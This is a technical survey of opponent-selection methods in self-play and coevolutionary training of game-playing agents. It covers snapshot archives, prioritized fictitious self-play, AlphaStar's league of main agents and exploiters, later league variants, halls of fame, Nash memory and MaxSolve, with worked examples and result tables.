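Giving past agents 20% of the games can fail to stop an agent from forgetting how to beat them, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the latest agent plays paper, the archive contains only rock, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the latest agent is the opponent in a share L of games, and rock in the rest, paper earns 1 − L on average and scissors earns 2L − 1. Staying with paper is better only if L is below two thirds. At 80%, paper earns 0.2 and scissors earns 0.6, so the agent switches to scissors and loses to rock.

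In a game such as Dota 2, one network can often hold both old and new skills, so playing past agents in a small share of games may be enough to retain the old ones. An 80/20 split therefore suits games in which agents mainly forget skills they could have kept. If each gain requires a loss elsewhere, past agents need a larger share of the games, and the developer may also have to deploy a mixture of agents.

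### Recent snapshots or the whole history

Another option is to draw opponents with equal probability from a window of recent snapshots. Trapit Bansal and colleagues introduced this rule in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2018). A setting between 0 and 1 determines where the window begins. At 0 the window includes the whole history, at 0.5 the more recent half, and at 1 only the latest snapshot.

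*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* points out that sampling equally from the whole history favours early snapshots over the course of a run, because they are available for longer. When the archive holds n snapshots, each has a 1/n chance of being the opponent. If one snapshot joins after each game, the first plays about 6.8 of 500 games on average, the 250th about 0.7 and the 450th about 0.1. Since the first agents often play almost at random, the researchers worried that learners would spend too much time on poor opponents.

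One proposed correction gives each snapshot a weight of one over the square of its distance from the end of the archive. Every snapshot then plays about one game over a long run. But at any moment the newest snapshot gets about 61% of the games and the ten newest get 94%, so the learner rarely meets old opponents. Sampling from a window over the more recent half of the archive also removes most of the bias, without concentrating games on the very newest snapshots. Each snapshot plays about 1.4 games before it leaves the window.

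The researchers compared these rules on ten-round rock-paper-scissors, in which agents remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 snapshots from each training run and played each one against all the others from that run.

| Opponents during training | Results among the 100 snapshots |
|---|---|
| Latest version only | Each beats its immediate predecessors, but the run cycles |
| More recent half, equal shares | Most beat the snapshots in their window but lose to those just outside it |
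| Whole history, equal shares | Most beat earlier snapshots and lose to later ones |
| Whole history, corrected weights | The run cycles |
| PSRO with equilibrium weights | Those after the 37th lose to the 20th to 26th |

Sampling equally from the whole history gave the steadiest progress, despite the bias towards early snapshots. Correcting that bias made training close to naive self-play. With the half-history window, agents lost to old opponents soon after they stopped practising against them, which suggests that deleting snapshots is risky. These agents also won and lost by wider margins than agents trained on the whole history, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to a smaller set of opponents.

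Each of these results comes from a single run, although the researchers describe the runs as typical. They measured each win rate over only 30 games, so individual figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. The game is also small and strongly cyclic, which favours keeping old opponents. In a more transitive game, an agent would learn little from repeatedly beating very weak early snapshots.

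The ranking also changes when whole populations compete. All the methods ended up about equal in relative population performance, and naive self-play did slightly better than both PSRO and equal shares for the whole history, possibly because it had quickly produced all three hands to mix. Training against the whole history therefore benefited the individual agents, which matters most to a developer who plans to deploy only one.

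### Two systems from 2026

In two recent systems with simulated robots, agents play at least half of their games against the latest opponent. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, agents learn games such as sumo, boxing and air hockey. They play 60% to 80% of their games against the latest snapshot and split the rest equally among the older ones. A new snapshot is added to the archive every 2,000 training updates, so a run of 70,000 updates produces 35.

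Loading a different opponent for each of the 4,096 parallel games would take too much memory, so the researchers divide the games into ten groups, each with one opponent, and draw new opponents every 200 updates. There are 100 draws between one snapshot and the next. Near the end of a run, 20 to 40 of those draws go to the archive's 34 older snapshots, or about one each.

In three runs per game, the final agents won or drew more than half of their games against every snapshot. In boxing, they won more than 80% of their games against every earlier snapshot. This is good evidence that the agents had not forgotten how to play against their predecessors, but it does not show that they needed the archive, because the comparison did not include agents trained without one. Four people played 20 games of sumo against the final agent and won two.

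*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) does make that comparison. It trained a team of three simulated drones to catch a fourth in a net, with a separate archive for each side. Half of the games were against the latest opponent and half were against past opponents. The past opponents that the learner found hard were played more often, a method from the AlphaStar league. Each side trained until its performance against the other side's whole archive passed a threshold, then added a snapshot to its own archive, and the other side began training. The next table compares these pursuers with pursuers trained only against the latest opponent. Each figure is the percentage of 10,000 attempts that ended in a catch.

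| Evader | Pursuers trained against the latest opponent only | Pursuers trained against an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 69% | 88% |
| Trained against the latest opponent only | 51% | 93% |
| Trained against an archive | 23% | 88% |

The first row is the fairest test, because neither group of pursuers had trained against the hand-written program. In the second row, the pursuers trained without an archive did worse even though they had trained alongside that evader. The last row favours the pursuers trained with an archive, since they had practised against earlier versions of the same evader. Gavin and Bronz did not test an archive in which every past opponent was played equally often, so their results show the combined benefit of keeping past opponents and playing the hard ones more often.

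Neither study compared different shares of games against the latest opponent, so the reasons for and against each choice come partly from these experiments and partly from the arguments about cycles and copies.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Save snapshots at fixed intervals | Simple and needs no test games | Can fill the archive with near-copies |
| Save only after passing a threshold | Avoids storing agents that have not improved | A badly chosen threshold adds lucky agents or none |
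| Remove near-copies | Stops one style from dominating the games | Requires at least part of the payoff table |
| Keep only a recent window | Spends fewer games on very weak opponents | Agents may lose to the snapshots that have left it |
| Give the whole history equal shares | Steadiest progress in repeated rock-paper-scissors | Wastes games in a mostly transitive game |
| Give the latest opponent 50–80% | Keeps most games close to the agent's own level | May leave too little practice to prevent a true cycle |
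| Favour past opponents that still win | Concentrates practice on remaining weaknesses | Needs up-to-date results to detect forgetting quickly |

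## The AlphaStar league: adding agents that search for weaknesses

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Its archive held past versions of AlphaStar and copies of other agents trained only to find ways of beating it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that training against a mixture of all past strategies had not produced strong enough agents. DeepMind compares the agents it added to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in the player's game, without trying to beat everyone else.

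*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls the learning agents and their stored copies the league. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 members. Every agent started as a copy of one that had learned to imitate human games and was better than 84% of ranked human players. The final agents, one for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

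### Playing the hardest opponents more often

An agent that samples its archive equally spends many games on players it almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritized fictitious self-play, or PFSP, which chooses opponents according to how the learner currently does against them. If x(B) is the learner's probability of beating stored player B, the probability of drawing B is

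f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)), summed over every candidate C.

The default weighting, f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, favours opponents that beat the learner, and a larger p gives them a larger share of the games. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the learner's own level. The next table shows how each rule divides the games among three opponents.

| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
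|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 70% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 42% |
| 40% | 33% | 63% | 80% | 48% |

The default weighting matters most when a large archive contains one rare but effective counter-strategy. For example, a learner might beat 899 stored players in 95% of games but lose 90% of its games to one other player. Equal sampling would give that player one game in 900, so the learner could ignore it and barely lower its average win rate. With p = 2, that player gets 26% of the games. Training then comes closer to maximizing the learner's worst result, and so to meeting the spinning-top theorems' condition that a new agent beat every member of the population.

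The default can match a weak learner mostly with opponents it rarely beats, which gives it little signal about what works. If the learner wins 2% of its games against one opponent and 40% against another, p = 2 gives the first opponent 73% of the games, while x(1 − x) gives that opponent 8%. Vinyals and colleagues used x(1 − x) for main agents that were struggling and for the exploiters that target them.

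PFSP can also steady a learner in a cyclic game. For example, an archive might hold rock, paper and scissors, while the learner plays paper 40% of the time and the other two hands 30% each. Counting a draw as half a win, the learner wins 55% against rock, 50% against paper and 45% against scissors. With p = 2, PFSP gives these opponents 27%, 33% and 40% of the games. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, paper averages −0.13 per game against that mixture, rock +0.07 and scissors +0.06, so the learner shifts away from paper, which it was overusing, and back towards equilibrium. With small steps in naive self-play, it would only circle the equilibrium.

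This works only if the learner changes gradually. A learner that always plays paper meets scissors in 80% of its games. If it switches entirely to the best response, rock, it then meets mostly paper and switches to scissors, so it cycles in the opposite direction from naive self-play.

PFSP also depends on accurate win rates. Under the default weighting, an opponent that the learner always beats gets no games, so if the learner forgets how to beat it, the loss of skill won't show up in training games. AlphaStar's developers ran separate evaluation games throughout training to keep the estimates current. An old opponent's weight can therefore increase again, whereas OpenAI Five's quality scores never rise.

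### Main agents and exploiters

For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The three roles differ in whom they play, when the league stores a copy, and whether the agent then restarts from the imitation agent.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Beat every player | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find strategies that no player in the league can beat |
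| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their earlier snapshots if the exploiter loses too often | All past players |
| **When the league stores a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After winning more than 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After winning more than 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
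| **Restart after storing** | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

A main agent took about 12 hours to complete 2 billion steps, where a step is one decision by the agent. Restarting an exploiter from human play encourages variety, because it may then find a different weakness. An exploiter doesn't have to be robust, because a strategy that beats the current main agent is useful even if it loses to many other players.

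If a main exploiter's chance of beating the current main agent is below 20%, it plays half of its games against earlier snapshots of the main agents. Snapshots are sampled in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of beating that snapshot. Playing these easier opponents lets the exploiter learn enough to challenge the current main agent.

Main agents never play an exploiter that is still learning, only copies that the league has stored. By the time they face a main exploiter's copy, the main exploiter itself has already restarted from scratch. The archive therefore keeps the exploiters' strategies available for main agents to train against.

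A main agent plays 50% to 65% of its games against past players, compared with 20% in OpenAI Five's training. The figure varies because the 15% share for forgotten players and strong past exploiters goes to self-play when there are none of either. The other 35% to 50% of games are against current main agents, which is below the two-thirds limit from the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

A developer who copies these rules has to define what counts as forgotten. A low win rate against a past snapshot is not enough, because a recent snapshot is always about as strong as the current agent. *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, from the open-source training library DI-engine, illustrates this problem. It first checks for past main exploiters that beat the main agent in more than 70% of games. If there are none, it checks for past main-agent snapshots that the current agent beats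 in less than 70% of games, a condition the newest snapshot will nearly always meet.

For example, an improving agent might win 95%, 90%, 80%, 65% and 50% of its games against five snapshots, from oldest to newest. The agent has forgotten nothing, but the code would give the newest snapshot 59% of the games meant for forgotten players. The code includes a step that would prevent this, but its developers have switched it off. The step works backwards from the newest snapshot, dropping snapshots as long as the win rate keeps rising. If the agent won only 40% of its games against the second-oldest snapshot, the step would drop just the two newest snapshots, and the second-oldest would get 89% of these games.

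### What the archive and the exploiters contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league separately in a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss-against-Protoss games. They limited these experiments to 10 billion steps, about 5% of a main agent's full training. The next table compares ways of choosing opponents in a league with no exploiters. The last column is the agent's lowest win rate against its past versions, averaged over training.

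| Opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against the past |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions, equal shares | 1143 | 69% |
| All past versions, PFSP | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |

In this test, playing past versions greatly reduced forgetting, and the way the agent sampled them had almost no effect on how much it forgot. But agents that played only past versions were much weaker, probably because they had too few opponents at their own level. PFSP recovered 130 of the lost Elo points, and adding games against the latest version recovered the rest. The full mixture was only 21 points above naive self-play, so it would be expected to win barely more than half of its games against a naive self-play agent.

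The 46% for naive self-play also suggests forgetting rather than full cycling, since the rock-paper-scissors loop would score close to 0% on this measure. Training also penalized AlphaStar's agents for departing from human play, which may have limited how much they could forget.

Adding exploiters raised strength much more. Main exploiters raised the main agent's test Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1824. Relative population performance, given here on a scale where 50% is an even match, rose from 6% for the league of main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both types.

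There are three reasons to treat these gains with caution. The 57 test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured main agents that had practised against similar players. The leagues with exploiters also trained more agents, so if the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent, those leagues used more computation in total. If the short runs stored a copy every 2 billion steps, as the full league did, each main agent had only five past versions by the end. Forgetting might be a larger problem over a run twenty times as long.

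The opponent comparison probably also understates the value of PFSP. It used only main agents, but PFSP should help most when an archive contains exploiters with rare strategies that equal sampling would rarely select. Measuring that benefit would require comparing PFSP with equal sampling in a league with exploiters.

### Cycles in the full league

Vinyals and colleagues then counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league, including only those in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 consisted only of main agents.

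Part of this difference arises because far more of the possible trios include an exploiter. Main agents contributed roughly 260 of the 900 players, which makes 2.8 million trios of only main agents and 118 million with at least one exploiter. About 2.5% of the trios with an exploiter formed cycles, compared with 0.007% of those without, so cycles were still about 360 times as common when an exploiter was involved. StarCraft II has many possible cycles, and the main agents avoided nearly all of them.

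The league's equilibrium is further evidence of this, since it gave most of its weight to recent players at each stage of training. Player 40, for example, had positive weight from its creation on day 20 until newer agents displaced it five days later. By contrast, the oldest snapshot in the earlier five-snapshot example kept a third of the weight.

Both results concern opponents from the same league, so they show only what Miconi called historical progress. For a wider test, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents to follow particular human strategies. They used no exploiters in this training and kept the validation agents out of the league. The main agents also improved steadily against them.

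The researchers did not test the full league with either the archive or the exploiters removed, so they could not separate their effects at this scale. In the short experiments, the archive alone prevented most of the forgetting, while the exploiters made the main agents stronger against other opponents.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as evidence that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters may instead have become less able to find the weaknesses that remained. By the end, a new main exploiter had at most 4 billion training steps to learn to beat an agent that had trained for almost 50 times as long.

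Huang, Wu and colleagues found support for this second explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). In their reproduction of AlphaStar, the exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. They also point out that strong human players easily beat the original AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive buildings. AlphaStar's developers had given the cannon rush as an example of the strategies in their validation set.

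Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to pursue. AlphaStar's main agents could already receive a description of a human strategy, such as which buildings to construct and in what order, along with a reward for following it. Huang and colleagues extended this to exploiters, using 193 strategies from human games. Each time an exploiter restarts, it becomes one of three types:

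- **Original (20% of restarts):** it searches freely, as in AlphaStar.
- **Exploitative (30%):** it starts as a copy of the current main agent and practises one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. This can reveal weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units.
- **Explorative (50%):** it starts from the imitation agent and learns one of the strategies that the main agent follows least accurately. This can reveal whole plans that the main agent has neglected.

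ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building out of sight and get a reward for scouting that improves the prediction. Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and the AlphaStar reproduction for ten days, using the same amount of computation for each, then tested each main agent against every player in both leagues.

| | AlphaStar reproduction | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
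| Main agent's average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The exploiters account for only part of this improvement. The researchers ran each version for five days and played the resulting main agents against one another. The lowest win rate was 6% for the reproduction and 50% for ROA-Star. With only the new exploiters or only the opponent prediction, it was at most 21%. Exploiters given random strategies also helped, but less than those given strategies chosen from the main agent's record.

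Even ROA-Star's exploiters probably rarely reached their 70% threshold early. Its main agent trained for 44.2 billion steps over 50 days. If its main exploiter trained for as long and always used its full limit of 400 million steps, the league would have stored about 110 copies. It stored 113, so very few exploiters can have reached the threshold before the limit. AlphaStar's league shows a similar pattern. At about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, the time limits alone would have produced about 1,000 players in 44 days, and the league had almost 900.

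An exploiter that falls short of a 70% win rate can still be useful practice for the main agent. With p = 2, an exploiter that wins 40% of its games gets 64 times as many games as a player that wins 5%. Developers should record how often exploiters succeed and how often they run out of time. If nearly all run out of time, their failure is only weak evidence that the main agent has no weaknesses left.

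Games against people are another check. AlphaStar's rating came from anonymous games on a public server, where opponents could not study it over a series of matches. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the rating did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. Huang and colleagues had three professionals play 20 games each against ROA-Star, with time to watch replays and plan. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the other two. It led each player at first, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits.

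### Making exploiters more varied or faster

The league method also takes a lot of computation to reproduce. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a Zerg agent in a league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, following AlphaStar's rules. *TStarBot-X* reports that their system generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and used it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed. The agents kept improving, but after five days the league still contained few distinct strategies.

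Han and colleagues then retrained their imitation agent on six sets of human games, each featuring particular units or strategies, and used the resulting agents as starting points for exploiters. Other exploiters continued training from stored agents, so the archive supplied starting points as well as opponents. These changes produced a wider range of strategies. The researchers also wrote rules to guide the main agent in certain situations. The main agent won 14 of 15 games against three skilled human players, but this doesn't show how much the new exploiters contributed.

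Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, made exploiters learn faster instead. An exploiter normally gets a reward only at the end of a game. But it trains against a frozen main agent whose network already estimates how well the main agent expects to do, so the exploiter can use this estimate as immediate feedback. Its reward for taking action a in situation s becomes

r(s, a) − αγ max Q(s′, a′),

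where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the situation the main agent faces next, and max Q is the value the main agent expects from its best action there. The discount γ makes later results count for less, and α controls how much the estimate matters. The extra term drops out when the game ends. A small α limits the harm from a wrong estimate, which is likely because the main agent has never played this exploiter.

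The researchers tested this on duels in the fighting game For Honor, using a league of main agents and main exploiters but no league exploiters. An exploiter had to beat the current main agent in 85% of games before joining the league. They compared the new method with an ordinary exploiter and with two exploiters that received extra rewards, one for hitting the opponent and one for not being hit. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. The hit-based methods produced nine in their best runs, and the ordinary method produced fewer. The researchers then played the best main agent from each method against the others.

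| Exploiter used in training | Main agent's win rate against the one trained with ordinary exploiters |
|---|---|
| Minimax | 80% |
| Rewarded for hitting | 76% |
| Rewarded for not being hit | 33% |

The last row shows that more successful exploiters do not always produce a better main agent. Exploiters rewarded for not being hit succeeded more often than ordinary ones, but the main agent trained with them lost two thirds of its games against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. They may have taught their main agent to beat only a narrow, defensive style. The comparison uses the best of three runs for each method, so luck could explain some of the differences.

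### Smaller leagues since 2024

Later projects have kept only parts of the league. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses a small league for the bluffing card game Coup. It stores a copy of the main agent every 50,000 games, then trains a new exploiter from random weights for another 50,000 games. The exploiters therefore take about as much training as the main agent.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a racing agent against its own past versions in 75% of races, using an archive that grows to about 55 snapshots. In the rest, the agent plays a fixed set of 20 policies from other training runs, including four that learned to drive fast laps without opponents. No new exploiters are trained during the run. The fixed policies add variety for a known amount of compute, but they cannot adapt to new weaknesses in the agent.

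*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) also gets most of its variety in opponents from outside self-play. Its learner plays hand-written bots in 40 parallel games and frozen agents chosen by PFSP in 16 more. The frozen agents are one strong earlier agent and snapshots of the learner taken every 200 updates.

The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead uses its old snapshots to learn to exploit mistakes. It trains against a fixed-size league with Elo ratings, which becomes stronger over time, and against a separate archive of older versions, which are kept because they may play badly. A developer who wants an agent with this ability should not delete old snapshots merely because they are weak.

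*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) extends exploiters beyond zero-sum games. It trains a rule for updating policies over six rounds, each with a new exploiter. It keeps all the exploiters and plays earlier versions of the rule against them. It then computes the mixture of exploiters that minimizes the highest score any earlier version can get, and uses this mixture as part of the next round's training. When players' interests partly overlap, an exploiter can hurt the learner without benefiting itself, so the method scores exploiters by how much the learner loses, regardless of their own gains.

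Exploiters learned during training can also work better than a fixed opponent. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies agents that share a resource and must stop a free-rider from taking too much. Agents trained against a growing set of learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51 on a measure of exploitability, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for agents trained against one fixed opponent that always claimed the resource. With no protection, the score would be 6. This supports training against exploiters, but does not show whether they work better than snapshots of the agents' own past.

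An agent trained in a league can still be easy to beat. *FightLadder* (2024) used a league to train agents on the game Street Fighter, then froze them and trained a new opponent against each. The opponents won about 94% of their games, whichever side of the screen the frozen agent played on. The paper nevertheless concluded that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust than simpler methods do.

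### Winning without a league

Two studies of Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game, give opposite impressions of whether a league is necessary. Players expand across a grid, see only the area near their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), naive self-play produced an overly aggressive agent that good defenders could beat. An agent trained with a population of opponents won 78% of its games against the self-play agent. The population-trained agent also received rewards for gathering land and armies, which accounted for some of that gain. It won 70% of its games against an agent trained with those rewards but without the population.

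A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) described a stronger agent trained by naive self-play, with no archive, human data or extra rewards. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks and beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The paper also cites work by Rudolph and others in which carefully tuned learners of this general kind matched or beat PSRO and neural fictitious self-play on standard games with hidden information.

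The agent they deployed does use its past, but not as an opponent. It averages the network's weights over training, with more emphasis on recent versions:

θ̄ₜ = τθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − τ)θₜ,

where θₜ is the current set of weights, θ̄ₜ is the average and τ controls how slowly old versions fade. Straka and colleagues found that this averaged network consistently played better than the latest one. It is different from the average in fictitious play, which mixes the past agents' actions, and the learner never trains against it.

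The 2026 result shows that an agent can beat the best human players of a fairly complex game without a league. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because an opponent trained specifically against the frozen agent might find weaknesses that people missed. Since naive self-play needs far fewer resources, a developer can reasonably try it first, then test the agent against its past versions and a new opponent trained to beat it. Losing to past versions would be a reason to add an archive, and losing to the new opponent would be a reason to add exploiters and store them too.

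## Archives in populations that change by selection

AlphaStar and the other agents described so far learn through a training algorithm that adjusts their networks after they play. A population can also change by selection. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of agents, copies the better scorers with small random changes called mutations, and discards the rest. In competitive coevolution, the scores come from matches between evolving agents. Such a population can lose a skill without any agent forgetting it, because the agents that had the skill may leave no copies.

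Karl Sims's early method for evolving simulated creatures that competed for a box has the same weakness as naive self-play. As Miconi and Channon describe it in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, every member of one population was scored against the current champion of the other, and the two populations took turns. The champion changed every generation, so the direction of selection could change too fast for improvements to add up.

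### The hall of fame

In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed keeping the champion of every generation in a "hall of fame". New agents play current rivals and a sample of these old champions, so selection favours agents that can still beat their predecessors.

Rosin and Belew combined the hall of fame with two other techniques, which Lubberts and Miikkulainen explain and test in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network* (2001). The first, competitive fitness sharing, gives an agent 1/Nⱼ points for beating opponent j, where Nⱼ is the number of times j lost, so beating an opponent that rarely loses is worth more. In the earlier five-snapshot example, snapshot 1 wins only one of its four pairings, against snapshot 5, but earns a full point because no other snapshot beats snapshot 5. Snapshot 3 beats two opponents but earns only 0.67 points, because others beat them too. The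 second technique, shared sampling, picks a varied set of opponents by repeatedly adding one that does well where those already chosen do badly. Rosin found that a random sample worked just as well for the hall of fame.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen evolved networks to play Go on a small board. One population tried to play well, while the other tried to exploit the first one's weaknesses, much like AlphaStar's main agents and exploiters. The researchers then removed each technique in turn and counted how many generations the networks needed to beat the rule-based program gnugo.

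| Technique removed | Average generations needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Hall of fame | 12 |
| Shared sampling | 20 |
| Competitive fitness sharing | 29 |

The hall of fame helped, but less than the other two techniques. Gnugo was a weak opponent on such a small board, and the test measured how fast the networks improved rather than how much they forgot.

As a hall of fame grows, selection depends more and more on a fixed history. With equal sampling, only a tenth of the old champions that an agent meets come from the last tenth of the run. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" and offer it as an explanation for why, in the predator-prey experiments by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano mentioned earlier, some agents trained against an archive lost to agents trained without one. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019)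 adds that testing against ever more old opponents can make a population settle too early on a mediocre strategy.

One remedy for cycling is to add opponents from outside the run. Nogueira Collazo, Cotta and Fernández-Leiva (2014), in *Virtual player design using self-learning via competitive coevolutionary algorithms*, found that populations with a hall of fame still cycled in a simple strategy game, even when they controlled the archive's size and variety. For a second game, Planet Wars, they added a fixed "hall of celebrities" of the game's built-in programs and a strong program by other researchers. A promising agent entered the hall of fame only after beating a randomly chosen celebrity three times. They report that this reduced cycling.

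Developers can also keep only one reference opponent and replace it less often. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) does this with an opponent called a marker, which changes only when the population meets set criteria. The right threshold for replacing the marker depends on the size of the game and its equilibria. Developers rarely know these in advance, so a second procedure adjusts the threshold during the run.

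### Nash memory and MaxSolve

A hall of fame does not specify which of its champions to use as the final result. Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, addressed this with Nash memory, which stores two sets of strategies. The first set, N, holds the strategies with positive weight in the equilibrium of everything stored. The second, M, holds the others in reserve, up to a fixed number. An update has four steps:

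1. New strategies from the evolving population play against the equilibrium mixture of N.
2. Those that win on average join N and M in a single payoff table.
3. Linear programming finds the equilibrium of that table. The strategies with positive weight become the new N, and the rest go into M.
4. If M is too large, the algorithm discards some of its members, for example those with the lowest scores.

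This is close to PSRO with equilibrium weighting, except that new strategies come from evolution rather than from training a best response. The equilibrium mixture of N is also the final result.

The five snapshots show why M matters. After the first four, N contains only snapshot 4, which beats the others, and M contains snapshots 1 to 3. When snapshot 5 is added and beats snapshot 4, the new equilibrium mixes snapshots 1, 4 and 5. If M had room for only two strategies and dropped the lowest scorer, snapshot 1 would already be gone. The equilibrium would then put all its weight on snapshot 5, which loses to snapshot 1.

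Ficici and Pollack describe Nash memory as a ratchet because its mixture steadily approaches the quality of an equilibrium as the search goes on. If the algorithm discards nothing, the mixture never loses on average to any strategy found so far. But, as with PSRO, the mixture can become more exploitable by strategies the search hasn't found yet.

The researchers tested Nash memory on one of the abstract number games from *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, which have built-in cycles. It outperformed the dominance tournament, but N can grow past 50 strategies even in such a small game. The original guarantee also covers only symmetric games. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games in which the players have different roles, with a separate memory for each.

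MaxSolve, which de Jong introduced in 2005, searches for a single agent with the highest average score against all opponents. It keeps a limited number of agents, rejects duplicates, and replaces the worst performers with new agents that do better. De Jong proved that its solutions improve steadily by this standard, and it was more efficient than an earlier archive method on a test problem. The proof cannot rule out a decline against opponents that the algorithm has not found, since no algorithm can score an agent against those. *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (2005) examines whether even an algorithm that stored everything it found would report steadily better solutions. Ficici's proof, described earlier, guarantees this for an equilibrium but not for a high average score.

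Simione and Nolfi describe a stricter variant for the board game Othello. It adds an agent only if that agent beats every member of the archive, then removes the oldest member. This is the replacement rule from the spinning-top theorems. The rule requires matches without chance, since a lucky win could otherwise admit a weak agent.

*Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) gives a method for proving when a coevolving population without an archive will reliably keep an equilibrium it has found. The results apply to strict equilibria, where any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. Rock-paper-scissors has no strict equilibrium, because its only equilibrium is an equal mixture of the three hands, and every hand earns the same against that mixture.

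### Four methods on predator and prey robots

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, by Nolfi and Pagliuca, compares three archives with a method that has none. The researchers evolved neural networks for simulated wheeled robots in a square arena three metres wide. Predators try to touch the prey as quickly as possible, while the prey try to escape for as long as possible. The prey's score is one minus the predator's. Prey have a higher top wheel speed, 10 radians per second against the predators' 8.5, which keeps the contest balanced.

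In each generation, a parent network produces 40 slightly altered copies. Each copy plays ten matches against ten different opponents, and the algorithm moves the parent's weights towards those of the copies that score well. The four methods differ in where the opponents come from:

- **Archive** is a hall of fame. It stores the best copy from every generation and draws ten opponents with equal probability.
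- **Maxsolve\*** is based on MaxSolve and stores at most 25,000 opponents. To make room, it removes agents that do no better than some other stored agent against opponents from any stage of the run.
- **Archive\*** evolves ten separate populations per side, which all add champions to a shared hall of fame and draw opponents from it.
- **Generalist** keeps 80 parents on each side and no archive. Every 20 generations, it copies ten parents and trains the copies against ten selected opponents. It then tests them against all 80 opponents and keeps only those that outperform the worst parents.

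The last step of Generalist works like a validation set in machine learning. A copy that has improved against its ten training opponents but become worse against the other 70 is likely to fail the test. In the original version, Simione and Nolfi also chose varied training opponents by sorting all 80 into ten groups of opponents with similar results and taking the best from each group.

Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps, including the steps Generalist used for its tests. Nolfi and Pagliuca then chose one champion predator and one champion prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey.

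| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist was significantly better than the other three methods for both predators and prey, and Archive* was significantly better than Archive. Maxsolve* and Archive did not differ significantly. Individual matches varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.4.

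According to the abstract, all four methods "lead to global progress in the long term", but only Generalist can produce global progress during evolution. Nolfi and Pagliuca saved robots at the start of each run and at ten later stages, then played the robots from every stage against opponents from every stage. With all four methods, later robots usually did better than earlier ones against both past and future opponents, so each method made progress over the whole run. But robots sometimes became worse from one stage to the next with the three archive methods, while Generalist's robots improved at every stage.

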